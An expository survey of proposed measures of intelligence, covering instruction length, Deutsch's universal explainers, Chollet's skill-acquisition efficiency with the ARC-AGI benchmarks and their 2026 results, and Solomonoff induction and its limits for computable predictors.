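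Deep Blue does much better with a change such as valuing bishops slightly more. Campbell and colleagues could make it by editing a number, and the machine would play accordingly from the next move. A grandmaster given the same advice might need months to lose the old habit. A measure would therefore have to specify which changes count, and how much, as well as how to quantify the difficulty of a change.

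It would also have to combine the length of the instructions, the time taken and the instructor's skill into one number. Levin's Kt combines length and time by adding one bit for each doubling of the running time. Taking three minutes instead of one second therefore adds only seven or eight bits for the person, which is trivial beside the thousands of extra characters that the laptop needs. But there is no such rule for converting the instructor's skill into bits, and that skill is what best separates Kasparov from Deep Blue.

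Length looks like the easiest of the costs to define exactly. For a system *S* and a task *T*, we could write

R_S(T) = min { ℓ(m) : S performs T after receiving message m }

and call a system more intelligent if *R* is lower on average over some set of tasks. The trouble is that the length of the message depends on what the instructor and the system already share. The rules above take 17 words because the listener knows whist. Someone who has played other card games needs an explanation of tricks and of following suit, and someone who has never seen a pack of cards needs several pages. The laptop's 10,000 characters likewise assume that it already has an operating system and the software to run the code.

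A manufacturer could exploit this by installing programs in advance. Picking one program out of 1,024 takes ten bits, and picking one out of a million takes twenty. A laptop with a million card games on its disk would therefore need shorter instructions than any person to play one of them, by the same trick as Block's lookup table.

To prevent this, the measure needs a fixed language and a fixed starting point for every system. But a person cannot read machine code and a bare laptop cannot read English, so one of them needs a translator, and the measure has to include the translator's length. The invariance theorem guarantees that this extra length is the same for every task, but a translator for English would be much longer than the rules of a card game.

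If we fix the language anyway and ignore speed and memory, the same theorem implies that *R* differs between two universal machines by at most a constant. On sufficiently complicated tasks, a washing machine's processor with unlimited memory would therefore score about the same as a supercomputer.

### Are people universal explainers?

The physicist David Deutsch accepts a similar conclusion about minds. In an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, he starts from the premise that the laws of physics make computation universal, so a program could in principle imitate anything a physical object does, in any level of detail. Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, applies this to brains. Since universal computers can imitate one another, a human brain can think anything that an AGI can, limited only by speed and memory. Technology can raise both limits, as writing already has.

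Besides arguing that people can run any program, Deutsch calls them *universal explainers*, meaning that they can understand anything that has an explanation. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, reproduces his argument from *The Beginning of Infinity*. The astronomer Martin Rees had speculated that parts of reality might be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees. Deutsch replies that computers can make up for any lack of speed or memory. If we lack something else, he argues, then Rees is claiming that part of the world is inexplicable, which Deutsch considers tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural. On this view, people differ from one another, and from any future AGI, only in speed, memory and knowledge.

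In the interview *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Deutsch about the differences between people. More than a fifth of American adults fall into the lowest level of a national literacy survey and cannot find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. Patel asked whether they could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch answered that, except in cases of brain damage, such people lack software. They could learn, but they would have to want to, and they might have to absorb a whole culture first. He thinks someone could in principle install a human mind in an ape by rearranging its neurons, although he considers the experiment highly immoral.

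Patel replied by pointing to twins. Identical twins adopted at birth by different families have IQ scores that correlate at about 0.8, roughly as closely as one person's scores on different days. We would expect this if the differences lie in hardware. Deutsch said that correlations are everywhere and that some unmeasured factor might explain this one. His example was how adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half, since they might treat children with similar traits alike. Patel objected that nobody has identified such a factor. Deutsch is right that a correlation does not prove a fixed limit, but Patel's objection seems strong because the correlation is so high.

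Other critics doubt that anything physical is universal. One participant in the online discussion argues that a universal machine has infinite memory and people do not, which limits the theories they can hold in mind. Another replies that people can make more memory whenever they need it. The objection also applies to every computer ever built. Davis quotes a 1947 lecture in which Turing said that his theoretical machines needed infinite memory, but still called real digital computers "practical versions" of the universal machine. A person with a large supply of paper may be close enough to universal in the same practical sense.

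Brains, unlike laptops, also can't be wiped and reloaded. Innate structures, such as the inborn grammar that Noam Chomsky proposed or Immanuel Kant's categories of perception, might permanently restrict what people can think. A defender of Deutsch can answer that wiping is unnecessary. A laptop keeps its circuits when it emulates an old games console, and a person with pencil and paper can follow the steps of any program, whatever grammar they were born with. At one step per second, though, they would need about 32 years to do what a computer running a billion steps per second does in one second.

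They might also finish without understanding the result. One commenter says that, with an infinite notebook and unlimited time, he could probably calculate a certain astronomically large number without grasping it. Another remembers that as a small child he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic, but would have had no idea why he was doing it. Deutsch's defenders point out that he never equated computing with understanding, which is why he makes a separate claim about explainers. That seems right, but it weakens his position, because the theory of computation supports the claim that brains can run any program but not the further claim that people can understand any explanation. For that claim, Deutsch relies on his reply to Rees.

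A brain that can run the right program for a problem may still never find it, because blind search is too slow for all but the shortest programs. Deutsch agrees that the space of ideas is far too large to search exhaustively. He thinks people explore it through creative guessing and criticism, revising their objectives as they go. When Patel asked whether some problems might be insoluble, Deutsch answered that anyone who calls something impossible should explain why, as mathematicians do when they prove a statement undecidable.

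That demand is reasonable, but meeting it would not produce a measure of intelligence. Suppose two universal explainers would both eventually discover general relativity, one in ten years and the other in ten million. Deutsch would put them in the same category, but almost everyone else would want a word for the difference. If he is right, speed, memory and knowledge account for all the variation between minds, so a quantitative definition of intelligence has to be based on them.

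His account also counts against treating ease of reprogramming as a virtue. In the 2019 essay he describes every computer program so far as a "Totally Obedient Moron", and he expects an AGI that can learn chess to be able to refuse to play. Our card player can also refuse. If we measured intelligence by how easily *someone else* can redirect a system, both would score lower because they can refuse.

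### Systems that reprogram themselves

It therefore makes more sense to ask how well a system reprograms itself. Woodrow described intelligence in this way, as the "capacity to acquire capacity." *A General Theory of Intelligence* suggests measuring it by plotting a system's problem-solving capability against time and taking the slope of the curve as its intelligence. A system that runs on instinct has a slope of zero, however capable it is, while a system that learns at a steady rate has a constant positive slope.

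The original IQ formula was a crude version of this. It divided a child's mental age by their actual age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old scored 120. If all babies start from about the same point, that ratio compares the child's average rate of progress since birth with the normal rate.

Suppose one system scores 60 out of 100 on some broad test and stays there, while another starts at 20 and gains 5 points a week. The learner draws level after 8 weeks, but ranking by slope puts the learner ahead from the first day. After 16 weeks it reaches the maximum score, so its slope, and supposedly its intelligence, falls to zero. The slope also depends on teaching. A child who never goes to school may learn little despite having a great capacity to learn. Legg and Hutter discuss *dynamic tests*, which are meant to correct for this by giving everyone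 the same lessons during the test: the tester sets a problem, gives feedback and watches how the person adapts to the next one. Such tests are expensive with human testers but easier to automate for machines.

The time allowed for learning also matters. Legg and Hutter argue that solving a hard problem immediately is a matter of experience, while solving it in the very long run may only require trying everything. They place intelligence between these extremes, as the ability to adapt as quickly as the problem allows.

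Language models complicate the distinction between reprogramming a system and talking to it. A model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, normally stay fixed after training. But when a user types the rules of the card game, or a few worked examples of an unfamiliar task, the model will often do the task straight away, which researchers call *in-context learning*. The prompt is data that works as a program. Davis explains that Turing's universal machine also made the distinction between program and data less clear, because it reads the description of another machine as data.

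Such a model does extremely well on all three measures. It needs about as many words of instruction as the person does, it starts within seconds, and anyone who can describe the task can instruct it. A model that writes code can also replace the programmer listed in the laptop's row of the table. But the instructions are short because the model has already learned from an enormous amount of text, including the rules of whist.

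Achille and Soatto's 2025 theorem on learning and search gives a way to separate the contribution of training from that of the prompt. If a good strategy for a new game takes 60 bits to specify from scratch, and training has supplied 40 of them and the prompt 10 more, the model has about 1,000 candidates left to try. With the same prompt and no training, there would be 2⁵⁰ candidates, which would take about 13 days to try at a billion per second. The prompt shortens the search by a factor of about 1,000, and training by a factor of about a trillion.

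The theorem also implies that a model does no better than blind search if neither its training data nor the prompt contains anything that shortens the description of the solution. A clever prompt can direct a model to what it has learned and add some information, but it cannot make up for a large amount of missing information.

What a model learns from a prompt is also temporary. The prompt does not change the weights, so the next conversation starts without the new skill unless someone, or the system itself, saves notes and adds them to the new prompt. By contrast, a person who learns the card game on Monday can usually still play it on Friday.

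Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues (2021) come close to a definition based on self-reprogramming when they consider treating a system's skill in a field as its ability to consistently generate the instructions or programs that solve tasks there. This removes the need for an outside programmer, which was the main objection to the laptop. But a system that already had every program stored would still get the highest score, and they accordingly criticize existing benchmarks for not measuring how efficiently a system acquires a new skill.

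## Is intelligence the efficiency with which a system learns new skills?

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) proposed a definition under which a store of ready-made programs has almost no intelligence. Chollet argued that skill is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can produce it by building knowledge of a task into a system or by giving the system unlimited training data. Either way, the system may perform very well without being able to cope with anything new.

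We rarely notice the difference between skill and intelligence in people, because anyone who plays chess well must have learned it, presumably with abilities that would also help them learn other things. Deep Blue's skill doesn't imply such abilities, because its engineers built in most of its chess knowledge. Chollet uses this to explain why people tend to stop calling an ability intelligent once a machine has it. The chess program is only a product of the engineers' intelligence. So no single task can demonstrate intelligence, unless the task is itself to learn many new tasks.

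Suppose two students both get 80% in a Spanish exam. One grew up speaking Portuguese and took lessons for three years, while the other knew only English and took lessons for six months. They are equally skilled, but most people would call the second the better language learner. Ordinary speech gives some support to treating this ability as intelligence, since, as Chen remarks, we call children gifted more for learning fast than for knowing a lot. Chollet's definition divides what a system achieves by the sum of its prior knowledge and the experience it gained while learning.

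### Difficulty, priors and experience

In Chollet's set-up, a system practises a task and then produces a *skill program*, a fixed procedure for doing that task. For example, an algorithm for training neural networks might produce a network that plays one video game. Only the skill program is tested, and skill is its average score over everything the test could contain.

The other quantities are all lengths of programs. They need one addition to Kolmogorov complexity: *K*(*x* | *y*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *x* when it has *y* to work from. Let *s* be the shortest program that reaches the required skill on the test, *f* the shortest program that gets everything right in practice, and *a*₀ the system before it starts practising. The **generalisation difficulty** of the task is then

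GD = K(s | f, a₀) / K(s)

The difficulty is the fraction of the solution that is still missing given both the untrained system and the simplest program that fits the practice examples. If the test repeats the practice, the difficulty is 0.

In an example from Chollet, a learner sees two points on a line, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". A very short program that answers "true" for anything above zero fits both points, but it fails on the test point −0.1, which is also "true". A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one would have succeeded. Chollet concludes that a program must be longer to be ready for the unexpected, and that the simplest summary of the past can be a bad guide to the future. He says that a ten-year-old who had learned only the simplest way to get as much candy as possible would be poorly educated.

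A system's **priors** are the fraction of the solution that it has before practice:

P = [K(s) − K(s | a₀)] / K(s)

Only knowledge relevant to a skill counts towards a system's priors for that skill. Adding an encyclopedia of birds to a chess learner, for example, hardly increases its priors for chess.

**Experience** is the relevant information that reaches the system during practice. If *a*ₜ is the system at step *t*, and *d*ₜ is the data it receives at that step, then

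E = Σₜ [K(s | aₜ) − K(s | aₜ, dₜ)] / K(s)

Each term is the amount by which the new data could shorten the rest of the solution, given what the system has already absorbed. Noise therefore adds nothing, and a repeated lesson counts each time until the system learns it. If a fast learner absorbs everything in ten steps and a slow one needs a hundred, the fast learner's experience stops growing after the tenth step, even if the lessons continue.

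For one task and one course of practice, the score is GD / (P + E). The full definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* averages this over courses of practice, which Chollet calls *curricula*, and over a stated set of tasks, the *scope*:

I = average over tasks T of [ ω_T × θ_T × Σ_C Pr(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

Here θ_T is the level of skill that counts as solving task *T*, ω_T is how much we value solving it, and Pr(*C*) is the probability of curriculum *C*. The sum includes only curricula that raise the system's skill to at least θ_T, so a system that learns a task half the time gets roughly half the credit.

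### Two learners

Suppose a task has a difficulty of 0.5 and its shortest solution is 2,000 bits long. Two systems each start with 1,000 relevant bits, and both reach the required skill.

| | Quick learner | Slow learner |
|---|---|---|
| Priors | 1,000 bits, so P = 0.5 | 1,000 bits, so P = 0.5 |
| Experience | 1,000 bits, so E = 0.5 | 9,000 bits, so E = 4.5 |
| P + E | 1 | 5 |
| Score, 0.5 / (P + E) | 0.5 | 0.1 |

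The quick learner scores five times higher, though both would get the same score on a test of skill alone. The ratio doesn't depend on the length of the solution, which cancels out when we compare the two scores.

The slow learner received 9,000 bits about a 2,000-bit solution because it had to encounter the 1,000 bits it was missing the equivalent of nine times before it learned them. The quick learner used every bit it received. A system that ends up with the shortest solution cannot do better than the quick learner's total of 1, since every bit of that solution has to come either from what the system already knew or from what it encountered. So the formula mostly measures how much of the available information a learner uses.

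The score also depends on how reliably a system learns. If the quick learner reached the required skill after only 40% of curricula, its score would fall from 0.5 to 0.2, still twice that of a slow learner that always succeeds.

### What the formula cannot supply

Nobody can calculate these scores, because they depend on *K*. We can find an upper limit on *K* for a single string, but priors and experience are differences between complexities, and subtracting one upper limit from another gives no limit in either direction. An estimate of the score could therefore be too high or too low, and we would not know which. The scores also depend on the choice of reference machine, which can shift *K* by a constant. A constant of 1,000 bits would outweigh the quantities in the example above.

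The scope is also a choice. Suppose one system scores 0.5 on spatial puzzles and 0.1 on languages, while another scores 0.1 and 0.4. If we value the tasks equally, the first leads by 0.30 to 0.25. If we value languages twice as much, the second leads by 0.45 to 0.35. Chollet accepts this and calls the task values the subjective frame of reference of his definition. He argues that nothing can learn from data without making assumptions about it, and that people learn human tasks so efficiently because of the assumptions they are born with. To measure human-like intelligence, he would therefore give weight only to tasks that matter to people. This deliberately breaks Legg and Hutter's requirement that a definition should not take human beings as the standard. Chollet's definition is precise only after we fix the tasks, their values, the required skill, the curricula and the reference machine.

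The formula also leaves out computing time. The shortest program for perfect chess is probably exhaustive search, which contains little besides the rules. By the formula's measure, anyone who knows the rules therefore already has nearly the whole solution, and the difficulty of perfect chess is near zero. Chollet lists computation, time, energy and risk as other kinds of efficiency that the definition could include, but in 2019 he thought information efficiency was the most useful for guiding research.

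*A Matter of Time* (2026) applies the suggestion to living things. It multiplies the skill gained by a measure of how well the system kept itself alive while learning, then divides by a combined measure of the data, energy, development and time required. This accounts for far more of what an animal expends in learning. But bits, joules and hours can't be added together until someone decides how many joules to count as equal to an hour, so each extra resource requires another choice.

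### Learning and having learned

Prior knowledge lowers a system's score on Chollet's measure even when the system learns perfectly. The generalisation difficulty can never exceed 1 − P, because a system can't lack what it already has. A chemist who knows nine-tenths of a new laboratory technique and learns the rest without wasting any experience has priors and experience that add up to 1. The difficulty for her is at most 0.1, so she scores at most 0.1. A beginner who learned the whole technique equally well could score close to 1, but his score for that technique would fall to zero once he had mastered it.

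Chollet would say that the chemist has skill, which he considers different from intelligence. His measure still has the same problem as the slope of a learning curve, which falls to zero once there is nothing left to learn. One remedy is to judge people only on tasks that are new to them, but this requires an endless supply of new tasks.

Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, deals with the problem by separating the useful information a system holds about its surroundings from the efficiency with which it gains more. Information is useful if it helps the system predict or control something that matters for its goals or survival. What he calls *acquisition efficiency* is the gain in useful information divided by the energy the system dissipates in gaining it. A trained system that has stopped learning has an acquisition efficiency of zero, but Djordjevic says that this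 is "not zero intelligence". The system still has its useful information and its *adaptive reach*, his term for its average rate of success over a range of environments.

He illustrates this with agents that see two bits, one of which determines the right action while the other is noise. One agent learns the rule, and another memorises all four combinations. Both act perfectly in training, and each holds one useful bit. Learning takes at least 16 units of energy for the rule learner and at least 24 for the memoriser, where a unit is the theoretical minimum for erasing one bit, so the rule learner is 50% more efficient. When the amount of noise varies, the rule learner has a reach of 1.00 and the memoriser 0.54. Once training stops, both have an acquisition efficiency of zero and differ only in reach.

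Chollet's formula partly avoids this objection because it scores what a system *would* learn from each possible curriculum, so a good learner keeps her score even when she isn't learning anything. Language models also keep some ability to learn after training, since they can pick up a task from a prompt. But the objection holds for a system that can no longer learn, and for tasks that a system has already mastered. In those cases, people often use the word "intelligent" to describe the skills and knowledge a system already has. If we had to choose between two surgeons for an operation tomorrow, we would want the one who knew more, regardless of who had learned faster. Someone deciding which student to train for the next thirty years would care much more about how fast each one learns.

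Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, reaches a similar position in a dialogue about Chollet's paper. He doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, but finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is one way intelligence shows itself. Chollet had already conceded much of this, writing that many definitions may be valid in different contexts and that he intended his own to point research in a useful direction, not to be the "one true" definition.

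### Puzzles that nobody can practise

Since nobody can compute the formula, Chollet recommends holding most of it fixed by comparing systems that face the same tasks, aim for the same level of skill and start with similar priors. The system that needs the least experience to reach that level is then the most intelligent.

Chollet tried to do this with a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now ARC-AGI-1). Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same rule turns the first grid into the second, for instance by recolouring the largest shape. The solver then gets a new grid and has to work out the size of its partner and draw it. Grids have up to 30 × 30 cells and ten colours. Chollet wrote 1,000 tasks with different rules and kept 200 of them private, so that neither a system nor its developers could prepare for them.

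The shared priors come from *Core Knowledge*, a theory in developmental psychology about what infants are born knowing. According to this theory, infants expect objects to persist and to move as wholes, expect some things to pursue goals, and have a basic sense of small numbers, shapes and space. The tasks avoid words, arrows, pictures of cats and anything else that a person has to learn. This is meant to prevent a language model from gaining an advantage from its training text.

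The early results supported Chollet's view that a system's skill at other tasks could hide how poorly it learns new ones. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that 913 teams entered a contest in 2020, and that the winner solved about 20% of the private tasks by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. The best entry in 2024 reached 53.5% with *test-time training*, which adjusts a model's weights on the examples in each puzzle before it answers. Larger language models did little better than smaller ones until OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before they answer. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but combined several rules in each task, which raised the average time people needed from about 30 seconds to about 5 minutes. The best contest entry that year solved 24%.

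The puzzles then stopped being new to the models. A developer can use a model to generate similar puzzles, check the answers automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, repeating this millions of times. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, believes that developers did something like this with the first two versions, deliberately or not. One piece of evidence is that Google's Gemini 3, given a puzzle only as digits with no mention of ARC or colours, correctly used ARC's colour code in its reasoning, referring to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. In Chollet's terms, such a model has large priors for these tasks, and the tasks are no longer difficult for it.

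### Why ARC-AGI-3 counts actions

The third version, which the foundation launched in March 2026, consists of 135 small games on a 64 × 64 grid. The player can use at most a few keys and an undo button, and click on cells. The player gets no explanation of the rules or the aim and has to work out both by acting. Only 25 of the games are public, and these are easier than the private ones and deliberately different from them.

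The designers used a version of Kolmogorov complexity to check that the games differed from each other. Two games were probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half the combined length of two separate programs. They also rejected levels that random play could beat more than once in 10,000 attempts.

In the older puzzles, every solver got the same few examples, so the score showed only whether those examples were enough. In a game, the player decides how much experience to collect. Each action gives the player something new to see, so the number of actions roughly measures the experience in Chollet's formula. Counting actions penalises blind trial and error, accounts for risk, since any move might lose the game, and works for both people and machines. However, a system can compute for an hour between moves without hurting its score, so the test measures how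 efficiently it uses information but not time.

The score for a level compares the system's actions with those of a middling successful player:

level score = (human actions / system's actions)²

Ten members of the public try each game for the first time. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. A system that takes fewer actions than the baseline gets a little extra credit, and later levels count for more.

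A game qualifies if at least two of its ten players finish it, so most people would presumably fail some of the games, even though the foundation states that people can solve 100% of them.

### How the scores moved in 2026

At launch, the best leading model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Claude Opus 5 followed with 30.2%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% under different conditions. The model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% by December.

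| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Task | infer one rule from examples | infer several combined rules | learn a game without instructions |
| Typical human time | 30 seconds | 5 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Early best score | 20% (2020) | 24% (2025) | 0.5% (March 2026) |
| Best score in late 2026 | at least 97.5% | at least 91.25% | 100% |

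The last column measures efficiency and the others measure correct answers, so the percentages cannot be compared directly across versions. A team called Fields Model scored the 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2 in a contest, using an open-source system that runs offline. Three other teams passed 85%, the threshold for a grand prize that nobody had won before.

Astra's two scores in September come from set-ups that differ mainly in memory. For the lower score, the model could carry forward only the notes it wrote. For the higher one, it also kept its private reasoning between moves, and the software condensed old material when the record got too long. OpenAI had pushed for keeping the reasoning in July. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the official set-up discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, and that the model's score rose from 7.8% to 38.3%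 when OpenAI kept it.

A player that forgets its reasoning after each move has to keep working out the same things, and Chollet's formula penalizes that repetition. Both scores are therefore legitimate, but they measure different systems, one with a memory and one with a poor substitute. The definition scores "a system" without specifying where the system ends. Nobody would test a person by wiping their memory after each move, which suggests that the higher score is the fairer comparison with people.

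However, extra software can also contain its designers' knowledge of the test. Researchers at Duke University built a set of tools and strategies, known as a *harness*, after seeing a few of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. The researchers had in effect supplied the skill themselves, as Deep Blue's engineers did. In his reply to OpenAI, Chollet rules out software made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but he allows general settings available to every user, provided that testers report the settings and the cost.

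### Are the tests about puzzles?

Aguilera Briones (2026) points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that every benchmark involves a debatable judgment about which abilities count. The ARC tests consist entirely of grid puzzles and grid games, so they might measure aptitude for those rather than a general ability to learn. A person can be very good at crosswords but slow to learn anything else, and the same might be true of a machine that is good at grid games.

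There is some evidence for this. Opus 5 was the first Claude model that Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The researcher Guanghan Ning tested it on Witness, his own private set of interactive puzzle games. It improved on its predecessor by far less there than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than the older model on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on that genre of game, although his test cannot show what Anthropic trained the model on.

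Scores on the benchmark have also failed to match ability elsewhere. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, wondered how GPT-5.6 Sol could carry out part of another model's training by itself yet score 7.8% on games that most people find fairly easy. *ARC-AGI-3* answers that today's reasoning models do well where they have extensive knowledge of the field and a computer can check their answers during training, as in programming. On Chollet's definition, such skill comes from priors and experience, so it is consistent with a low score on unfamiliar games. The foundation also argues that its earlier tests measure more than puzzle-solving, because progress on them coincided with the arrival of useful coding agents. This is fairly weak support, because scores on most benchmarks were rising at the time. In 2019 Chollet himself called for stronger evidence, saying that the makers of a test should establish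 statistically how well success on it predicts success at a range of real tasks.

Astra's results are harder to interpret. ARC Prize describes the model turning strange games into compact sets of logical rules and inventing its own shorthand to keep track of them, which is what efficient learning should look like. But a model that had practised on thousands of similar games might do the same. The formula distinguishes the two explanations by the size of *P*, the one quantity outside testers cannot measure. The novelty of the games was supposed to keep it small. The foundation expects each version of the test to become less useful in this way. It describes its target as the *residual gap* between AI and people, and plans to keep writing new tests as that gap changes, until nobody can think of a task that people learn more efficiently than machines.

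## Is intelligence closeness to the best possible predictor?

A player in an unfamiliar game has to guess, from very little evidence, what each move will do. A child learning a language and a scientist with a new instrument face a similar problem. If learning is mostly predicting well from limited data, we could compare every learner with the best possible predictor. Ray Solomonoff defined such a predictor in the 1960s. No computer can run it, so the proposal is to call a system intelligent to the extent that it comes close to Solomonoff's predictor.

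### A vote among all programs

*Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008) introduces the idea with a coin that is either fair, two-headed or two-tailed. Before the first toss, we consider the three possibilities equally likely. Four heads in a row rule out the two-tailed coin. A fair coin had a 1 in 16 chance of producing them, while a two-headed coin was certain to, so the odds are now 16 to 1 in favour of two heads. To predict the fifth toss, we average the predictions of the two remaining possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. The chance of heads is 1 if the coin is two-headed, which has probability 16/17, and 1/2 if it is fair, which has probability 1/17, so the probability of another head is 33/34.

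Solomonoff induction replaces the three coins with every possible program:

1. Run every program on the reference machine.
2. Keep the programs whose output begins with the data seen so far.
3. Give each one a weight of 2^(−length), so that each extra bit halves the weight.
4. Predict the next symbol by weighted vote.

In symbols, if *x* is the data so far and *b* is a possible next symbol,

M(x) = sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all programs p whose output begins with x

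probability that b comes next = M(xb) / M(x)

The weight of a program is the chance of writing it by flipping a coin for each bit. The reference machine must not accept any program that is the beginning of another, or the weights could add up to more than 1. Legg connects the method to two old principles. Epicurus advised keeping every hypothesis that fits the evidence, and William of Ockham advised against complicating an explanation more than necessary. Solomonoff's predictor follows both, since it keeps every hypothesis that fits but gives simpler ones more weight.

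In a common kind of IQ test question, the test-taker has to continue a sequence such as 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people would answer 10, which fits the formula 2k. Legg and Hutter point out that the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, but its next value is 58. Both formulas fit the data perfectly, so the data alone can't rule out either one. If the shortest program for 2k were 30 bits long and the shortest for the polynomial were 70 bits, because it has to store five coefficients, the first program would have 2⁴⁰ times the weight of the second. If these were the only two programs, the predictor would give 58 a probability of about one in a trillion.

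Infinitely many other programs also fit the sequence so far. One prints the even numbers up to 8 and then starts again at 2, and others do stranger things. Each program has a weight that depends on its length. If the next number is 58, the program for 2k is ruled out, and most of its weight goes to the polynomial, which had remained a candidate.

### How fast it learns

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that his predictor learns quickly from any computable source. Call the source μ. It may be random, like a biased coin, as long as a program can calculate its probabilities. At each step, take the difference between the predictor's probability for the next bit and the true probability, and square it. Over the whole infinite sequence,

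total expected squared error ≤ K(μ) × (ln 2)/2

For a source with a complexity of 100 bits, the limit is about 35. A prediction that is off by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the total, so on average the predictor can be off by 0.1 or more at most about 3,500 times over its whole run. It will learn the bias of a biased coin, though not how to predict individual flips.

The proof depends mainly on the predictor giving some weight to the true source. Legg describes a version of the predictor that combines probabilistic sources directly, and it agrees with the version above to within a constant factor. If the true source is 100 bits long, its starting weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the predictor always gives the data at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the probability that the true source gives them. Each poor prediction lowers the ratio between these two probabilities on average. Because the ratio can't fall below 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the predictor's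 total expected error is limited.

The theorem doesn't limit when the errors occur, and it allows large total errors for complex sources, nearly 350 million for a source of a billion bits. The program lengths also depend on the choice of reference machine. Above all, nobody can calculate the predictions, because a program that has printed nothing for a year might still print the next symbol tomorrow. Running the programs for longer gives better lower bounds on M, but we never know how far they are from the true value.

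### What would count as close?

We could measure how close a real system comes to the ideal by its average *loss* on typical data, such as English text. The usual loss is −log₂ of the probability the system gave to whatever came next, so the loss is one bit for a symbol given a probability of 1/2 and ten bits for one given 1/1,024. Alternatively, we could count how many more bits the system loses than the ideal does, and require the total to be small on every file in some collection. Or we could ask whether the system eventually learns to predict every source up to a given complexity.

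On a single file, average loss and extra bits always rank predictors the same way, because the ideal predictor's loss is the same for every comparison. On several files, the rankings can differ. Suppose we have 99 files of English and one of the digits of pi, each a million characters long. The ideal predictor would lose 0.8 million bits on each English file but only a few thousand on pi. We test three predictors. The text model is good at English but can only guess the digits of pi. The mixed model is slightly worse at English but also tries some short programs, including one for pi. The searcher runs every program of up to 10,000 bits and, if none fits, assigns equal probability to each of 256 characters.

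| | Average loss per character | Most extra bits on any file | Learns every source up to 10,000 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text model | 1.02 bits | 3.3 million | no |
| Mixed model | 1.19 bits | 0.4 million | no |
| Searcher | 7.92 bits | 7.2 million | yes |

Each predictor comes first once, so "approximates Solomonoff induction accurately" does not yet define a ranking.

Changing the loss function can also reverse the ranking of two forecasters. Suppose a sequence of a million bits is all 0s except for a single 1. One forecaster gives 0 a probability of 100% every time, and another gives it 99%. If we add up squared errors, the first scores 1 and the second about 101, so the first is far better. If we measure loss in bits, the second loses about 14,500 bits, but the first loses infinitely many because it gave a probability of 0 to something that happened.

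### Every real predictor has a blind spot

The searcher stops at 10,000 bits, and it needs some limit because no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence, as Legg showed in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). For any computable predictor, we can write a program that runs it, prints the opposite of its prediction, and repeats. The predictor is wrong at every step of the resulting sequence. The sequence is still computable, and it is hardly more complex than the predictor because the program that generates it is the predictor plus a few instructions.

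For example, suppose a predictor first guesses 0 and from then on guesses that the last bit will repeat. It gets every bit of the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on wrong, though a small child could continue the pattern. Guessing at random doesn't help either, because the program can print whichever bit the predictor considers less likely, and the predictor then does no better than a coin toss. Solomonoff's predictor avoids this only because it isn't computable, so no program can run it and print the opposite of what it predicts.

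On a sequence like this, a computable predictor loses at least one bit per symbol forever, while the ideal predictor's total loss is finite. The number of extra bits therefore has no upper limit for any real system, unless we restrict which files we count.

This also means that powerful predictors must be complex. If a predictor learns every sequence with a complexity of up to *n* bits, any sequence it fails to learn must have a complexity above *n*. But at least one such sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor, so the predictor must have a complexity of about *n* or more. Legg shows that slightly more than *n* bits is also enough. His predictor runs all programs of up to *n* bits and has a built-in count of how many of them produce output forever. It needs this count to determine when to stop waiting for the others.

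Simple predictors can learn some very complex sequences. One that always guesses 0 will eventually be right about a sequence of a billion random bits followed only by 0s. But no simple predictor can learn *all* sequences of even moderate complexity. For some of them, a predictor needs information that it could not get by observing the sequence for any length of time. Legg adds that Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits what mathematicians can prove about very powerful predictors, so we may not be able to recognise one by analysing it.

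If we score a predictor by the highest complexity up to which it can learn everything, it needs about n bits of built-in complexity to score n. This conflicts with Chollet's approach, in which built-in knowledge counts against a system.

### Why predicting is compressing

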